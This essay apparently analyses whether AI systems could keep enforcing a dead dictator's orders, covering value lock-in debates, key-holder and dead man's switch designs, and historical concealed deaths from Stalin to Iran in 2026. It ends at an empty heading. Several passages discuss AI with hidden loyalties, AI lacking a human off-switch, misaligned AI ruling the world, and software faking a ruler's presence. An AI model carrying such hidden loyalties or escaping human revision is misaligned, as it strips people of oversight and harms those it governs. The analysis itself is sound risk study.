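The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a system that never dies would keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software does not die either, but it changes and "consistently rots". He thinks the case for stable AI values relies on the idea that an AI system's values form a separate module that learning does not change, and he sees many good reasons to doubt that.

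Finnveden and colleagues do not rely on that idea, however. Their resets and votes are meant for systems whose values are mixed up with everything else they know. An institution made of software could do something close to bringing back its founders as they were on the first day, which a firm cannot do. This seems a good answer to Hanson's comparison, though it has a drawback. A copy that dates from the ruler's death knows nothing of what has happened since. After ten years it would need a long briefing before it could judge anything, and whoever or whatever writes the briefing could largely determine the verdict, much as Hobbes feared an interpreter could. Finnveden and colleagues partly address this by letting the copies discuss what other copies should be told, but they concede that some arbitrariness would remain. Experimenters have begun to measure how fast existing models drift.

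Another objection is that rival states would disrupt any society that a ruler tried to keep unchanged. Karnofsky writes in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that past emperors and dictators could not keep things as they were forever because they died, new generations replaced old ones, they could not monitor everything, and natural events disrupted their plans. He thinks advanced technology could remove all of these causes, but he is much less sure about competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside.

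He offers three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country to automate science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to staying out of each other's territory. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in this reasoning. Hanson doubts that any one power will leap so far ahead, and adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

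If alignment fails, the AI systems will not faithfully serve the ruler. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because such states control people by threatening them, and even the harshest techniques cannot frighten a machine into confessing or complying. Davidson and colleagues could answer that a ruler does not need to threaten a system that has been loyal from the start. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can produce that loyalty and verify it.

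Nobody yet knows how to align AI systems reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. The systems need not be smarter than people, and their values need only be close to those of their makers. They can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution can ban faster rivals. If even this version proved impossible, Finnveden and colleagues think a world ruled by misaligned AI systems would be more likely than politics as usual. The invented country would then have no living principal, and its AI systems would not be carrying out the dead ruler's will.

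AI systems already help to develop the next generation of AI, so an obligation to serve the ruler would also have to pass from each generation to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this problem for guarantees between states. It might be solved if each system refused to help build a successor that lacks the guarantee, but steering even a single system's behaviour is difficult, and steering it over many generations is presumably harder.

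Finally, Karnofsky accepts that a government able to lock in its society might choose not to. He replies that societies that decline lock-in will keep getting new chances to choose it, while a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to make it permanent. MacAskill describes how this might happen gradually, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who can probably hold power for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty.

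Lock-in could plausibly arise this way without anyone planning it from the start. But someone has to keep wanting it at each stage, and if the ruler dies in the eighth year, the rest of the work falls to his heirs or his AI systems. Karnofsky's point about repeated chances concerns many governments over a long period, and it gives no reason to expect any particular ruler to want his orders to outlast him.

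### One country instead of the world

Most of this argument is about an institution that dominates the world. A dictator usually rules one country, which has neighbours, imports its computer chips and may owe money abroad. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, totalitarian states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession plans. Automated police could suppress resistance, and AI that kept carrying out the ruler's orders could at least postpone a succession struggle, but neither would stop a foreign army. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and they set foreign intervention aside only by assuming a world government or something similarly expansive.

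Without dominance, other parts of the argument also weaken. A country that has to keep up with its rivals cannot rely on slow, expensive AI systems just because they are easier to align. It also cannot safely avoid drift by refusing to change. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was largely isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An apparatus that froze the country's technology to protect the ruler's intentions would leave it similarly exposed, and the country could not decide to rearm unless someone could revise the apparatus's orders.

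Foreign governments could also attack the apparatus directly, by hacking it, cutting off its spare parts or bribing its technicians. They might have good reason to, because a state whose ruler never answers messages is hard to negotiate with and alarming to its neighbours.

MacAskill thinks that a single country could still use AGI to lock in its institutions at home, but that this would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could stably keep its share of global power. It might be able to keep its share if weapons technology made defence much easier than attack. Past periods when defence had the advantage were temporary, since attackers eventually found ways round castles and trenches.

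A dead ruler's programme can do a great deal of harm without lasting for a million years. Suppose the apparatus has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, whether from invasion, sabotage or its own mistakes. Its chance of lasting a century is only about 0.6%, which is far from lock-in, but it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and in that time it could arrest a great many people. Drift also has less time to build up over ten years than over a century, and there are fewer new generations of AI to align.

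The ruler of one country may not need AGI, either. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas would be enough even for extreme stability. If AI systems handle surveillance and people still make the arrests, the programme can continue as long as those people obey, which they may do for a long time if they do not know that the ruler is gone. The argument for a few years of rule after death is therefore more modest than the argument for lock-in, and in most respects easier to believe. Such rule would also be less secure, because human staff could find out and stop obeying.

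### What a ruler can arrange for his death

While the ruler is alive and well, he can decide what his apparatus should do when he dies. He has roughly five options, which differ in who can revise his orders afterwards.

| What happens at his death | Who can then revise the orders | Is there a living principal? |
|---|---|---|
| The apparatus stops | Nobody, but no orders remain in force | No, but the apparatus no longer governs |
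| Control passes to a named heir | The heir | Yes, if the heir is alive and able to take over |
| Control passes to the office | Whoever holds the office | Yes, unless the office is vacant or in dispute |
| The orders continue until a key-holder changes them | The key-holder | Yes, if he knows he has the key and can use it |
| The orders continue with no key-holder | Nobody | No |

Only a system set up to continue with no key-holder is designed to govern without a living principal. Arrangements that pass control to an heir, an office or a key-holder can have the same result by accident, for example if the heir dies in the same air crash as the ruler, parliament fails to choose a president, or the key-holder forgets the password.

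A ruler who fears his own guards has a reason to choose an apparatus that stops when he dies. If his death would disband the automated police and end the officers' bonuses, everyone who depends on them will want him alive. But a foreign enemy could then disarm the country by killing him, and his family and inner circle would lose their protection the day he died. The inner circle would therefore have a strong motive to hide his death and fake his signals to the apparatus.

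Naming an heir protects the programme and probably the family, but it gives the heir a reason to want the ruler dead. The ruler could keep the name secret until his death, so that nobody knows who would gain by it. The heir would then take over unprepared, surrounded by people who had hoped to be chosen. The inner circle can plan more easily if the heir is named publicly. His friends can expect promotion, and his enemies have time to make peace with him or get rid of him.

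If control passes to the office, the ruler does not have to choose a favourite, but he gives up his say over who comes next. This suits officials who expect to keep their posts under any president, but does little for relatives and cronies whose position depends on the ruler himself. The apparatus must also be able to tell who holds the office. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal, and have no simple answer. If two people claim the presidency and the apparatus accepts neither, the dead ruler's orders continue unrevised until the dispute is settled.

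A key-holder gains more power than anyone else in the inner circle. He can hide the death and govern in the ruler's name, or announce it and bargain with the other claimants. The ruler gets continuity but must trust the key-holder not to use the key too soon. He could reduce that risk by dividing the key among several people. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for large groups of autonomous weapons, in which several people would have to approve an order before it took effect.

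Suppose the ruler divides the key among his wife, doctor, chief of staff and head of guard, and each of them is available and willing to act 90% of the time, independently of the others. They can revise the orders about 95% of the time if any three can use the key together, but only about 66% of the time if all four must agree. In practice, their availability and willingness would not be independent, because one air raid could kill all four and mutual suspicion could stop them from agreeing.

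A ruler might set up an apparatus that nobody can change after his death because he cares about his legacy. Finnveden and colleagues note that some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence over the future. He might also do it to protect himself while he is alive. Killing him would not let assassins take over the apparatus or let opponents stop the arrests, and there would be no key-holder to bribe or torture. A ruler's attempt to avoid being murdered could therefore leave his country with no living person in charge.

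MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could let people make irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if retaliation also hurts them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems that can make credible commitments may help people cooperate, but may also leave no recourse when the stakes are high and may enable extortion and brinkmanship.

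The commitment can deter people only if they know about it and believe it. That is difficult to achieve, because the people who build and maintain the apparatus have strong reasons to leave themselves a way in. If nobody held a key, the inner circle would have to live under orders they could not soften, even if the police arrested one of their own sons. Davidson and colleagues expect that hidden loyalties in advanced AI systems could be very hard to detect. They also recommend that autonomous weapons have a simple off-switch under human control, which a ruler who distrusted his staff would want to leave out. Even if he forbade a secret key, he could not easily be sure that his engineers had obeyed.

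### A renewal every thirty days

To stop or pass to an heir or an office when the ruler dies, the apparatus has to detect his death. He could use a dead man's switch that requires him to renew his authority every 30 days. Suppose a healthy ruler misses 2% of renewals for innocent reasons, such as a long flight or a broken phone, and that the misses are independent.

If the apparatus acts on a single miss, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of twelve renewals is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. In roughly one year in five, the police would stop work or the heir would take over while the ruler was alive and well. Waiting for several misses in a row makes this much less likely but delays the response to his death.

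| Misses in a row before the apparatus acts | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Time from death to action |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 21.5% | Up to 30 days |
| Two | Under 0.5% | 30 to 60 days |
| Three | Under 0.01% | 60 to 90 days |

A limit of three missed renewals almost eliminates false alarms, but it delays the response to a real death by two to three months, depending on when in the cycle the ruler dies. If he dies just before a renewal is due, he misses that one almost at once and the third about 60 days later. If he dies just after renewing, the third miss comes after 90 days. Until then the apparatus enforces a dead man's orders, and if nobody else can change them, the country has no living person in charge.

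Misses would not be independent. A war that cuts the ruler's communications in March may still be going on in April, and an illness that keeps him from one renewal may well keep him from the next. Suppose that after one miss the chance of missing the next renewal rises from 2% to 50%. The chance that a run of three misses begins at any given renewal is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, and false alarms occur in roughly 6% of years instead of fewer than one in ten thousand. They would also come at bad times, so the apparatus might shut down the police during an invasion or hand the country to an heir while the ruler was recovering from surgery.

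A ruler could allow more time between renewals of his orders during wartime, but rulers are also most likely to be killed then. He could make renewal as easy as pressing a button on his desk, but he could still do that with severe dementia. A face and voice check is harder to fake, but it would more often block renewal by a ruler who is still fit to rule, especially after a stroke.

Another weakness of an easy renewal is that someone else can do it. If the chief of staff holds the renewal key, he can keep renewing the orders every month after the ruler dies. He may be unable to change any of the three orders, but he can end them all by not renewing them, so he has the same crude power as a technician who can cut the electricity. In that sense the country still has a living principal. It would no longer have one if he set up a program to send the renewals automatically and then died.

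## Rulers whose death or incapacity was hidden

Like the chief of staff who keeps renewing a dead ruler's orders, many ministers, courtiers and wives have hidden a ruler's death or illness while the government carried on, for periods ranging from two days to several years. None of them had AI, but their cases show who made decisions when the ruler could not and what happened to his aims.

### Stalin, March 1953

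On the night of 28 February 1953, Joseph Stalin had four colleagues to dinner at his dacha outside Moscow. They left at four or five in the morning. The story of the next day comes mainly from his guards, whose memories Solovyov (1991) quoted in the magazine Partisan Review. The guards said Stalin had told them to go to bed, which he had never done before.

Stalin's guards were not allowed into his rooms unless he called. At noon they noticed no movement inside. A light went on at about half past six in the evening, and they waited, but he did not call. By half past ten they were arguing about who should go in. When the mail arrived, the dacha's deputy commander used it as a pretext to enter and found Stalin on the floor, conscious but unable to speak.

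The guards guessed that Stalin had been lying there since seven or eight. For those few hours, nobody knew that the ruler of the Soviet Union was incapacitated. The guards had a standing order not to disturb him, with no exception for a medical emergency, and by obeying it they delayed help for his stroke.

The guards telephoned the minister of state security, who referred them to Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief, and Georgii Malenkov, another of the dinner guests. Beria ordered them to tell nobody. He and Malenkov came at three in the morning, said that Stalin was sound asleep, and left. According to the guards' account in Partisan Review, the doctors arrived between half past nine and ten, about ten hours after the guards had found Stalin.

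These doctors had never treated Stalin, because his usual ones were in prison. According to Medvedev (1996), in *The doctors' stroke of luck*, one of his usual doctors advised him in 1952 to rest and give up daily business, and Stalin had him arrested. The police then arrested most of the senior Kremlin doctors, many of them Jewish, over an invented conspiracy known as the Doctors' Plot.

Accounts of that night conflict. Nikita Khrushchev, who was at the dinner, wrote in his memoirs that all four guests drove back to the dacha, but HMP Global Learning Network points out that he had reasons to obscure his own part. It also quotes Beria's biographer Amy Knight, who thinks the leaders may have deliberately delayed treatment and then covered this up. Some writers suspect poison, but The Moscow Times' *Study Supports Idea Stalin Was Poisoned* reports that even the historians who raised the possibility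 consider it speculation and think a brain haemorrhage is the most straightforward explanation.

The public learned of the illness on 4 March, two to three days after the stroke. The first bulletin dated the stroke a day late, which made the doctors' arrival look prompt. An official medical account written that June gave the same false date and stayed in the files for almost fifty years.

By then Stalin's colleagues were already dividing up his power. Malenkov and Beria made most of the decisions and the others approved them afterwards, according to the commentary on *V Kolonnom zale Doma soiuzov*, a *Pravda* report of 9 March 1953. Minutes that Medvedev cites show that about 300 officials met at 8 p.m. on 5 March, heard a report on Stalin's health, and had redistributed the top posts by 8.40. Malenkov had replaced Stalin as head of government by the time Stalin died at 9.50.

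Stalin's successors promised continuity. Their first communiqué, *Ot Tsentral'nogo komiteta* (*Pravda*, 6 March 1953), praised his "all-conquering teachings" but did not mention heavy industry or the struggle against imperialism, both standard in such documents under Stalin. The new government issued a large amnesty on 27 March. On 4 April, thirty days after Stalin's death, it freed the doctors accused in the Doctors' Plot and announced that the police had extracted false confessions from them. The CIA's *The Reversal of the Doctors' Plot and Its Immediate Aftermath* (1953) records the American embassy's view that this was concrete evidence of a break, since Stalin had either approved the case or engineered it. In June the communist side in the Korean War gave way on the return of prisoners, after publicly calling its position final. Some foreign communists credited the milder foreign policy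 to an article by Stalin, but the CIA's analysts found it hard to believe that anything but his death had caused it.

### Kim Jong Il, December 2011

North Korean state media announced Kim Jong Il's death at noon on Monday, 19 December 2011, and said he had died at 8.30 on Saturday morning. According to a New York Times article that Today republished, South Korean officials seem to have noticed nothing unusual in the intervening 51 hours. Their president flew to Japan for a summit and came home to a party for his seventieth birthday. The US government did not know about the death either.

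Korea JoongAng Daily's *In death, a clueless government* reports that the head of South Korean intelligence told a closed parliamentary meeting that only a small number of North Korean leaders knew Kim was dead. The army went ahead with a missile test on Monday morning, and military sources told Lee (2011), in *Seoul admits intelligence failure*, that the troops had not heard of his death. They were presumably following a schedule set while he was alive. To anyone watching from abroad, the launch suggested that everything was normal.

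In Lee's account of the closed meeting, the intelligence chief said that China had been as ignorant as everyone else, but in the Korea JoongAng Daily's account, he said there were signs that it had known early. Outsiders also do not know who was giving orders in Pyongyang that weekend.

The regime revealed Kim's death itself. At ten on Monday morning it gave notice of a special broadcast at noon, and officials in Seoul expected news about the nuclear programme. Twenty minutes before the broadcast, a group of North Korean defectors correctly predicted in print that Kim was dead. They based this partly on how sorrowful the announcer had sounded.

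What happened to Kim Jong-il's last wishes is hard to establish because the only text of them is of doubtful authenticity. Ahram Online's *N Korea missile, nuclear scheme in Kim Jong-Il's will* traces it to a Japanese weekly and a defector who ran a think tank in Seoul and said he got it from someone close to a senior official. Petrov (2012), in *What Did Kim Jong-il Want?*, describes the contents and says specialists had not agreed on whether the text was genuine.

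The document tells Kim's heirs to keep developing nuclear weapons and never drop their guard. It names his sister as executor, makes her and her husband, Jang Song Thaek, the chief advisers to his son Kim Jong Un, and asks that his eldest son, Kim Jong Nam, be allowed a comfortable life abroad. It also calls for peaceful reunification with the South and suggests opening road and rail links.

If the will is genuine, Kim Jong Un followed it on weapons but on little else. The Wilson Center notes that he had Jang executed in December 2013. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong Nam with a nerve agent at a Malaysian airport, in what American and South Korean officials called a North Korean assassination. *North Korea changes its flag for first time in 78 years* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the North destroyed sections of the roads and railways to the South in October 2024.

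There is better evidence about what happened to Kim Jong Il's advisers. Seven of them walked beside his hearse with Kim Jong Un, the heir he had chosen. According to Reuters' *The thinking behind Kim Jong Un's madness* (2017), none of them was still with Kim Jong Un six years later.

### Mullah Omar, 2013 to 2015

The Taliban concealed the death of their leader, Mullah Omar, for more than two years. He died on 23 April 2013, and the movement kept issuing statements in his name until July 2015.

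According to the Taliban's later official biography of their new leader, Akhtar Mansour, as reported by RFE/RL, several members of the leadership council and some religious scholars decided together to keep Mullah Omar's death secret outside his innermost circle. A main reason they gave was that NATO was due to end its combat mission in Afghanistan by the end of 2014. This account suits Mansour because it spreads the responsibility widely. A New York Times report, summarised in NDTV's *New Taliban Chief Deceived Others About Mullah Omar's Death* (2015), places more of it on him. It says that by the middle of 2013 he was the only senior figure with access to Omar, and that he may have passed on orders attributed to Omar while knowing that Omar was dead.

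The deception was easy because Omar had not appeared in public since 2001 and his followers were used to not seeing him. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *From Mullah Omar to Mansur* describes him as a leader in name only for many years, cited in holiday messages and important announcements while deputies ran the insurgency. Some commanders had last heard from him in 2008 or 2009 and were demanding proof that he was alive, according to a New York Times article reposted by Aboard the Democracy Train as *Afghan War's Convenient Myth*.

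The last message issued in Omar's name, more than two years after his death, suggested that he was open to peace negotiations, which raised hopes in Kabul. He might have agreed, but he left no known instructions about negotiations, and the people who wrote the message had their own reasons for wanting his authority behind it. A commander who disliked the talks had nobody to appeal to, because Omar, who could have overruled the message, was dead, and its writers had issued it under his name.

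The Afghan government announced Mullah Omar's death on 29 July 2015, two days before a second round of talks (MPR News, *Afghan government says Mullah Omar 'died in April 2013'*, 2015). The Taliban confirmed the death the next day but did not admit the date for another month. Dawn's *Afghan Taliban admit covering up Mullah Omar's death* reports that many insurgents accused the leadership of a cover-up, which deepened the movement's divisions. Mansour still became leader under his own name.

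### Salazar, 1968 to 1970

António de Oliveira Salazar, dictator of Portugal for 36 years, had a stroke and fell into a coma in September 1968. *Caetano Becomes Prime Minister of Portugal* (Pacino, 2023) records that Marcello Caetano succeeded him as prime minister on 27 September. Salazar then woke up, and until he died in July 1970 the people around him apparently let him believe that he still governed, although the public knew he had lost power.

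Time's *Portugal*, a report written fifteen months after Salazar was replaced as prime minister, says that his housekeeper and his doctor organised the pretence that he still governed. They kept newspapers and television from him, saying these would tire him. Former ministers came to meetings, where they would "politely ignore his directives". The president visited him several times, determined to tell him the truth, but could never find the words.

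In a more elaborate story that has become famous, the editor of a Lisbon daily printed a special copy for Salazar every night with all mention of Caetano removed. The Independent's *Fake news* repeats this story, relying on a book published decades later. It may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with Time's report that his housekeeper allowed him no newspapers at all. The story needs better evidence, although contemporary sources support the pretence itself well.

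Salazar could no longer revise his policies because nobody carried out his orders, yet much of what he had put in place survived. Caetano eased censorship, extended the vote to women and brought an opposition leader back from exile. But Time also reported in 1969 that he could change little in the African colonies, where a war tied up 130,000 troops and 40% of the budget. When he suggested that the war's cost should be an election issue, the army's chief of staff replied that "the army is vigilant". The war continued because generals and other conservatives wanted it, regardless of what Salazar thought. In 1974 army officers overthrew Caetano.

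A policy can therefore look like a dead or incapacitated ruler's standing order when living people are continuing it for their own reasons. An outsider looking at the invented apparatus would also have trouble telling whether the arrests of dockers continue after the ruler's stroke because nobody can stop them or because the head of the guard approves of the arrests.

### An emperor, a sultan and two presidents

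The oldest famous case is that of Qin Shi Huang, the first emperor of China, who died on a tour of his provinces in 210 BC. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, only the emperor's younger son Huhai, the chancellor Li Si, the eunuch Zhao Gao and a few other eunuchs knew. Servants kept taking food to the emperor's closed carriage, officials reported there, a eunuch inside approved their business, and a load of salted fish covered the smell of the body.

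The emperor had written to his eldest son, Fusu, telling him to come and conduct the funeral. The conspirators suppressed this letter, forged an edict that made Huhai heir, and sent Fusu an order to kill himself. The general with him suspected a trick and urged him to ask for confirmation, but Fusu obeyed at once. Some weeks later the procession reached the capital, where the conspirators announced the death and Huhai took the throne. In an early bamboo manuscript now at Peking University, the emperor himself approves Huhai as heir, so the forgery may not have happened.

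Sultan Suleiman died in September 1566 while his army besieged the Hungarian fortress of Szigetvár, shortly before it fell. His grand vizier, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, and a few household officers hid his death from the troops for about seven weeks and issued orders in his name. The vizier sent word to Suleiman's son Selim and revealed the death once Selim was close enough to take command. Suleiman would probably have approved, since the army took the fortress and his only surviving son inherited.

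Woodrow Wilson, the American president, was alive and sometimes lucid after his stroke on 2 October 1919. His wife Edith and his doctor decided who saw him, and the White House said he had nervous exhaustion. One of his doctors told a newspaper about the stroke the following February, but Wilson stayed in office until March 1921. Edith Wilson wrote in her memoirs about twenty years later that she made no decisions on public business and only chose what to bring to him and when. That claim rests mainly on her own word, and even if it is true, choosing what he heard gave her a lot of power.

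Wilson had refused to accept the Senate's main conditions for joining the League of Nations, and he still refused after his stroke. His supporters followed him, and the Senate rejected the peace treaty twice. This may be the closest of these cases to a standing order that nobody could revise, because no one else had the authority to compromise and Wilson, in his condition, would not. Some routine business did not need him, since under the American constitution a bill that the president neither signs nor returns within ten days usually becomes law if Congress is in session. Several bills became law this way while he was ill.

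Algerians knew that their president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, had had a stroke in 2013, but not how far he could still make decisions. He stopped giving speeches, and the government issued letters in his name. He won re-election in 2014 without campaigning in person. In 2015 nineteen public figures asked to see him because they doubted that recent decisions were his, and many people suspected that his brother Saïd was running the country. In February 2019 a letter announced that Bouteflika would seek a fifth term. Huge protests followed, the army chief turned against him, and he resigned on 2 April. It remains unclear how much he decided in the six years after his stroke. Similar doubts arose over Mojtaba Khamenei in Iran in 2026.

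### North Korea's rule by bequest

Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, died on 8 July 1994, and his death was public within two days. After that year, North Korea claimed that he still led the country, without hiding that he was dead.

In *North Korea's New Legacy Politics*, the anthropologist Kwon (2013) explains the official doctrine that a leader's political life continues forever after his physical death, and that everyone else must carry out his *yuhun*, the teachings and instructions he left behind. After Kim Il-Sung died, the posts of president and party chief stayed vacant for three years while the country mourned, according to Monash University's *Death of Kim Il-Sung*.

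A version of the preamble to North Korea's 1998 constitution, given in *Eternal leaders of North Korea* on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that the Korean people will hold Kim Il Sung in high esteem "as the eternal President of the Republic". Nobody else could hold the title. Columbia Law School's *1998* says that scholars call such a state, ruled by the deceased, a "necrocracy".

The idea of keeping Kim Il Sung as the only president apparently came from his son. In talks that the state published as Kim Jong Il's *Comrade Kim Il Sung Is the Eternal President of Our Republic* (2022), the son tells officials three days after his father's death that he is determined to do this, and he proposes abolishing the office. He turns down the presidency for himself, explaining that his father often told him not to get too absorbed in administration and the economy, and to concentrate on the party and the army.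 This is an official text published 28 years later, and an editor could have improved it. But if it is roughly accurate, the son was already citing private instructions to keep control of the two institutions that mattered most, and hardly anyone else could check them.

In practice the dead president, Kim Il Sung, had no powers. The 1998 constitution, which bears his name, made the National Defence Commission the highest body of the state, and his son Kim Jong Il was its chairman. The constitution also legalised some private income, wrote costs, prices and profits into law, and prepared for special economic zones. Kim Jong Il's government made these changes in response to famine and the loss of Soviet support.

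Kim Jong Un interpreted his father's legacy even more freely. In March 2013 he told the party's central committee that it must follow that legacy "without any divergence and without any compromises". He then announced a new policy of developing nuclear weapons and the economy together. Kim Jong Il had put the army first, even during a famine that killed enormous numbers of people. Kim Jong Un presented the change as his father's own teaching, which hard times had kept his father from carrying out, and traced it to a 1962 speech by Kim Il Sung.

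Kim Jong Un is an example of Hobbes's interpreter who becomes the legislator. Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il had said and written so much that their heir could find support for most of what he wanted. Where they had left no statement, he could appeal to wishes they had not lived to fulfil. Nobody in the country could safely tell him that he had misread his father.

The bequest may still have limited what the heirs could do. Kim Il Sung had left the great task of reunification with the South unfinished, and no successor renounced it for 29 years. A ruler who has to present each new policy as an old one will find some policies harder to adopt than others. But Kim Jong Il and, at first, his son may have kept the goal only because they found it useful, which would have produced the same outcome.

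In late 2023 Kim Jong Un dropped reunification without claiming that his grandfather would have agreed. He declared the two Koreas hostile states, and the North later removed a monument to reunification from Pyongyang. *North Korea drops unification goal, cements Kim as sole leader* (IANS, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the ruling party's revised charter had also dropped references to his predecessors' achievements. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the new constitution, published in November, removes "peaceful unification", puts less emphasis on the two dead leaders and gives Kim more power over the nuclear forces. Its preamble still names the dead men's doctrine as the state's sole guiding principle but no longer mentions an eternal president, according to the translation in *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)* (Pyongyang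 Examiner, 2026).

So the interpreters governed North Korea, and the dead man lent them his authority until one of them no longer needed it.

### Who steered, and whether they obeyed

The eight cases of concealment suggest that when a ruler dies or is incapacitated, living people take over the decisions, and that they often do things in his name that he would have opposed. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

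| Ruler | How long hidden | Who mainly gave orders | What became of his wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin Shi Huang | Some weeks | Li Si and Zhao Gao | Overturned, if Sima Qian is right |
| Suleiman | About seven weeks | The grand vizier | Probably carried out |
| Wilson | About four months | Disputed | Carried out on the peace treaty |
| Stalin | Two to three days | Malenkov and Beria | Partly reversed within weeks |
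| Salazar | 22 months, from him only | Caetano | Partly kept, notably the war |
| Kim Jong Il | 51 hours, by the official account | Unknown | His heir took over but discarded his advisers |
| Mullah Omar | 27 months | Mansour and other senior figures | Unknown |
| Bouteflika | Up to six years | Disputed | Unknown |

No government in these cases ran for long on orders that nobody alive could change. The closest cases were either brief, as when Stalin's guards waited outside his door for hours, or narrow, like the North Korean missile test and Wilson's unsigned bills. Wilson's refusal to compromise lasted longer, but he was alive and could in principle have changed his mind.

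Clear cases of insiders using a hidden ruler's name against him are rarer than the famous stories suggest. Only the ministers of China's first emperor clearly did so, and in a rival account they did not. Stalin's colleagues reversed his policies after announcing his death, and largely in their own names. It is unclear whether Mansour betrayed Omar's wishes or followed them. The best evidence for the second claim comes from North Korea's bequest, where the death was public.

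Four of the secrets ended when the insiders had arranged who would take over, or soon afterwards. Li Si, the grand vizier and probably Kim Jong Il's circle needed time to install a successor, and Stalin's colleagues needed a few days to divide his posts. After that, the dead or dying man's name was less useful to them than their own positions. The longest concealments involved rulers who were still alive, such as Wilson and Bouteflika, or whose followers had long since stopped expecting to see them, such as Omar.

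A successor who can take command of a human army has a reason to announce the old ruler's death. AI systems could weaken that reason. If they will obey only the dead ruler, the successor gains much less from the announcement, and he may do better to let the public believe the ruler is well.

Hiding a ruler's death or incapacity also required other people to act for him. Somebody wrote Omar's messages, answered for the emperor from inside the carriage and decided which papers reached Wilson's bed. Each of these people could reveal the secret, make a mistake or want something in return. Software can now do part of this work, and people have already suspected governments of using it this way, as when Gabon released a video of its ailing president, Ali Bongo, at the end of 2018.

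### The cases nobody knows about

These eight cases are well known because they are dramatic and the truth came out, so they cannot show how often rulers' deaths are hidden, how long a typical concealment lasts, or whether hiding a death helps a regime survive. Statistical studies that count all rulers who died in office are better suited to the last question.

A completely successful concealment would not appear in the historical record. Insiders cannot hide a ruler's death forever, but they can falsify its date. If they announce that a man who died in March died in May, and they all keep quiet, historians will credit him with two months of decisions he never made. Stalin's colleagues managed something like this for a single day, and the false date survived in an official file for decades. The figure of 51 hours for the concealment of Kim Jong Il's death depends on the regime's own statement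 of when he died. Foreign intelligence services failed to detect his death all weekend, so they might well have missed it if he had died on the Thursday.

The cases that never came to light may also differ from the known ones. Secrets tend to come out when insiders quarrel, when a rival stands to gain from exposing them, or when someone later wants to justify himself. If a ruler's staff all agreed on what he wanted and quietly did it until they were ready to announce his death, there would be little to expose. The record would then overrepresent ambitious ministers. The known cases are therefore good evidence that the people around a hidden ruler can direct the government themselves, but weaker evidence that they will usually act against his wishes.

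## Iran in 2026: advance instructions and an unseen leader

The war in Iran in 2026 added two cases that are still unresolved. On 28 February, American and Israeli airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and the whole country soon knew. For some days afterwards, parts of the armed forces apparently fought under instructions they had received before he died. His son Mojtaba then succeeded him, and nine months later the public has still not seen or heard Mojtaba as leader.

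### Thirty-one commands

Khamenei had been supreme leader for almost 37 years and had the final say on all state matters. According to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*, the first day's strikes also killed the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guards are separate from the regular army, and their task is to protect the 1979 revolution. They control Iran's ballistic missiles and had answered only to Khamenei.

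The Guards had spent two decades preparing to lose their leaders. In 2005 they announced a doctrine called mosaic defence. By about 2010, according to Connell's *Iran's Military Doctrine*, they had divided themselves into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and 30 for the provinces, and given local commanders more freedom to respond to threats. This would make it hard for an enemy to paralyse the force by striking its headquarters. Iranian planners had noticed that danger when they studied American wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans. A provincial corps can fight in its own zone without authorisation from the centre, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026). The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) says each corps has its own intelligence, weapons stockpile and command system.

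Iran had also prepared replacements for dead leaders. To Vima's *Tehran's Mosaic* links mosaic defence to an Iranian strategy of the "fourth successor", which means naming replacements several ranks down in advance. Khamenei did something similar at the top. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites a New York Times report that he had put Ali Larijani, the head of the Supreme National Security Council, in charge of steering the country during protests that winter. He had also made Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, his de facto deputy to command the armed forces if the United States attacked.

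Replacements keep a living person in charge, and advance instructions cover the times when a unit cannot reach that person. The Guards had designed their instructions mainly for an invasion. A defence specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* says the doctrine was meant to help provincial forces resist an invading army. A commander with orders to ambush any armoured column that enters his province can see whether a column is there. Iran faced no such invasion in the first weeks of the 2026 war, and its forces instead fired missiles and drones at other countries. A commander cut off from Tehran could not know what his government was negotiating with those countries.

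The instructions seem to have kept the forces fighting. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) compares 2026 with a twelve-day war in June 2025, when Israel killed key Iranian generals early and Iran's missile salvos became less coordinated and less effective. Carvalho and Rego think mosaic defence took effect only in 2026, when Iran kept fighting on several fronts despite even heavier losses among its leaders. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mosaic defence, because Iran may have seen the American military build-up before the second war and had time to plan for it.

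### "Not our choice"

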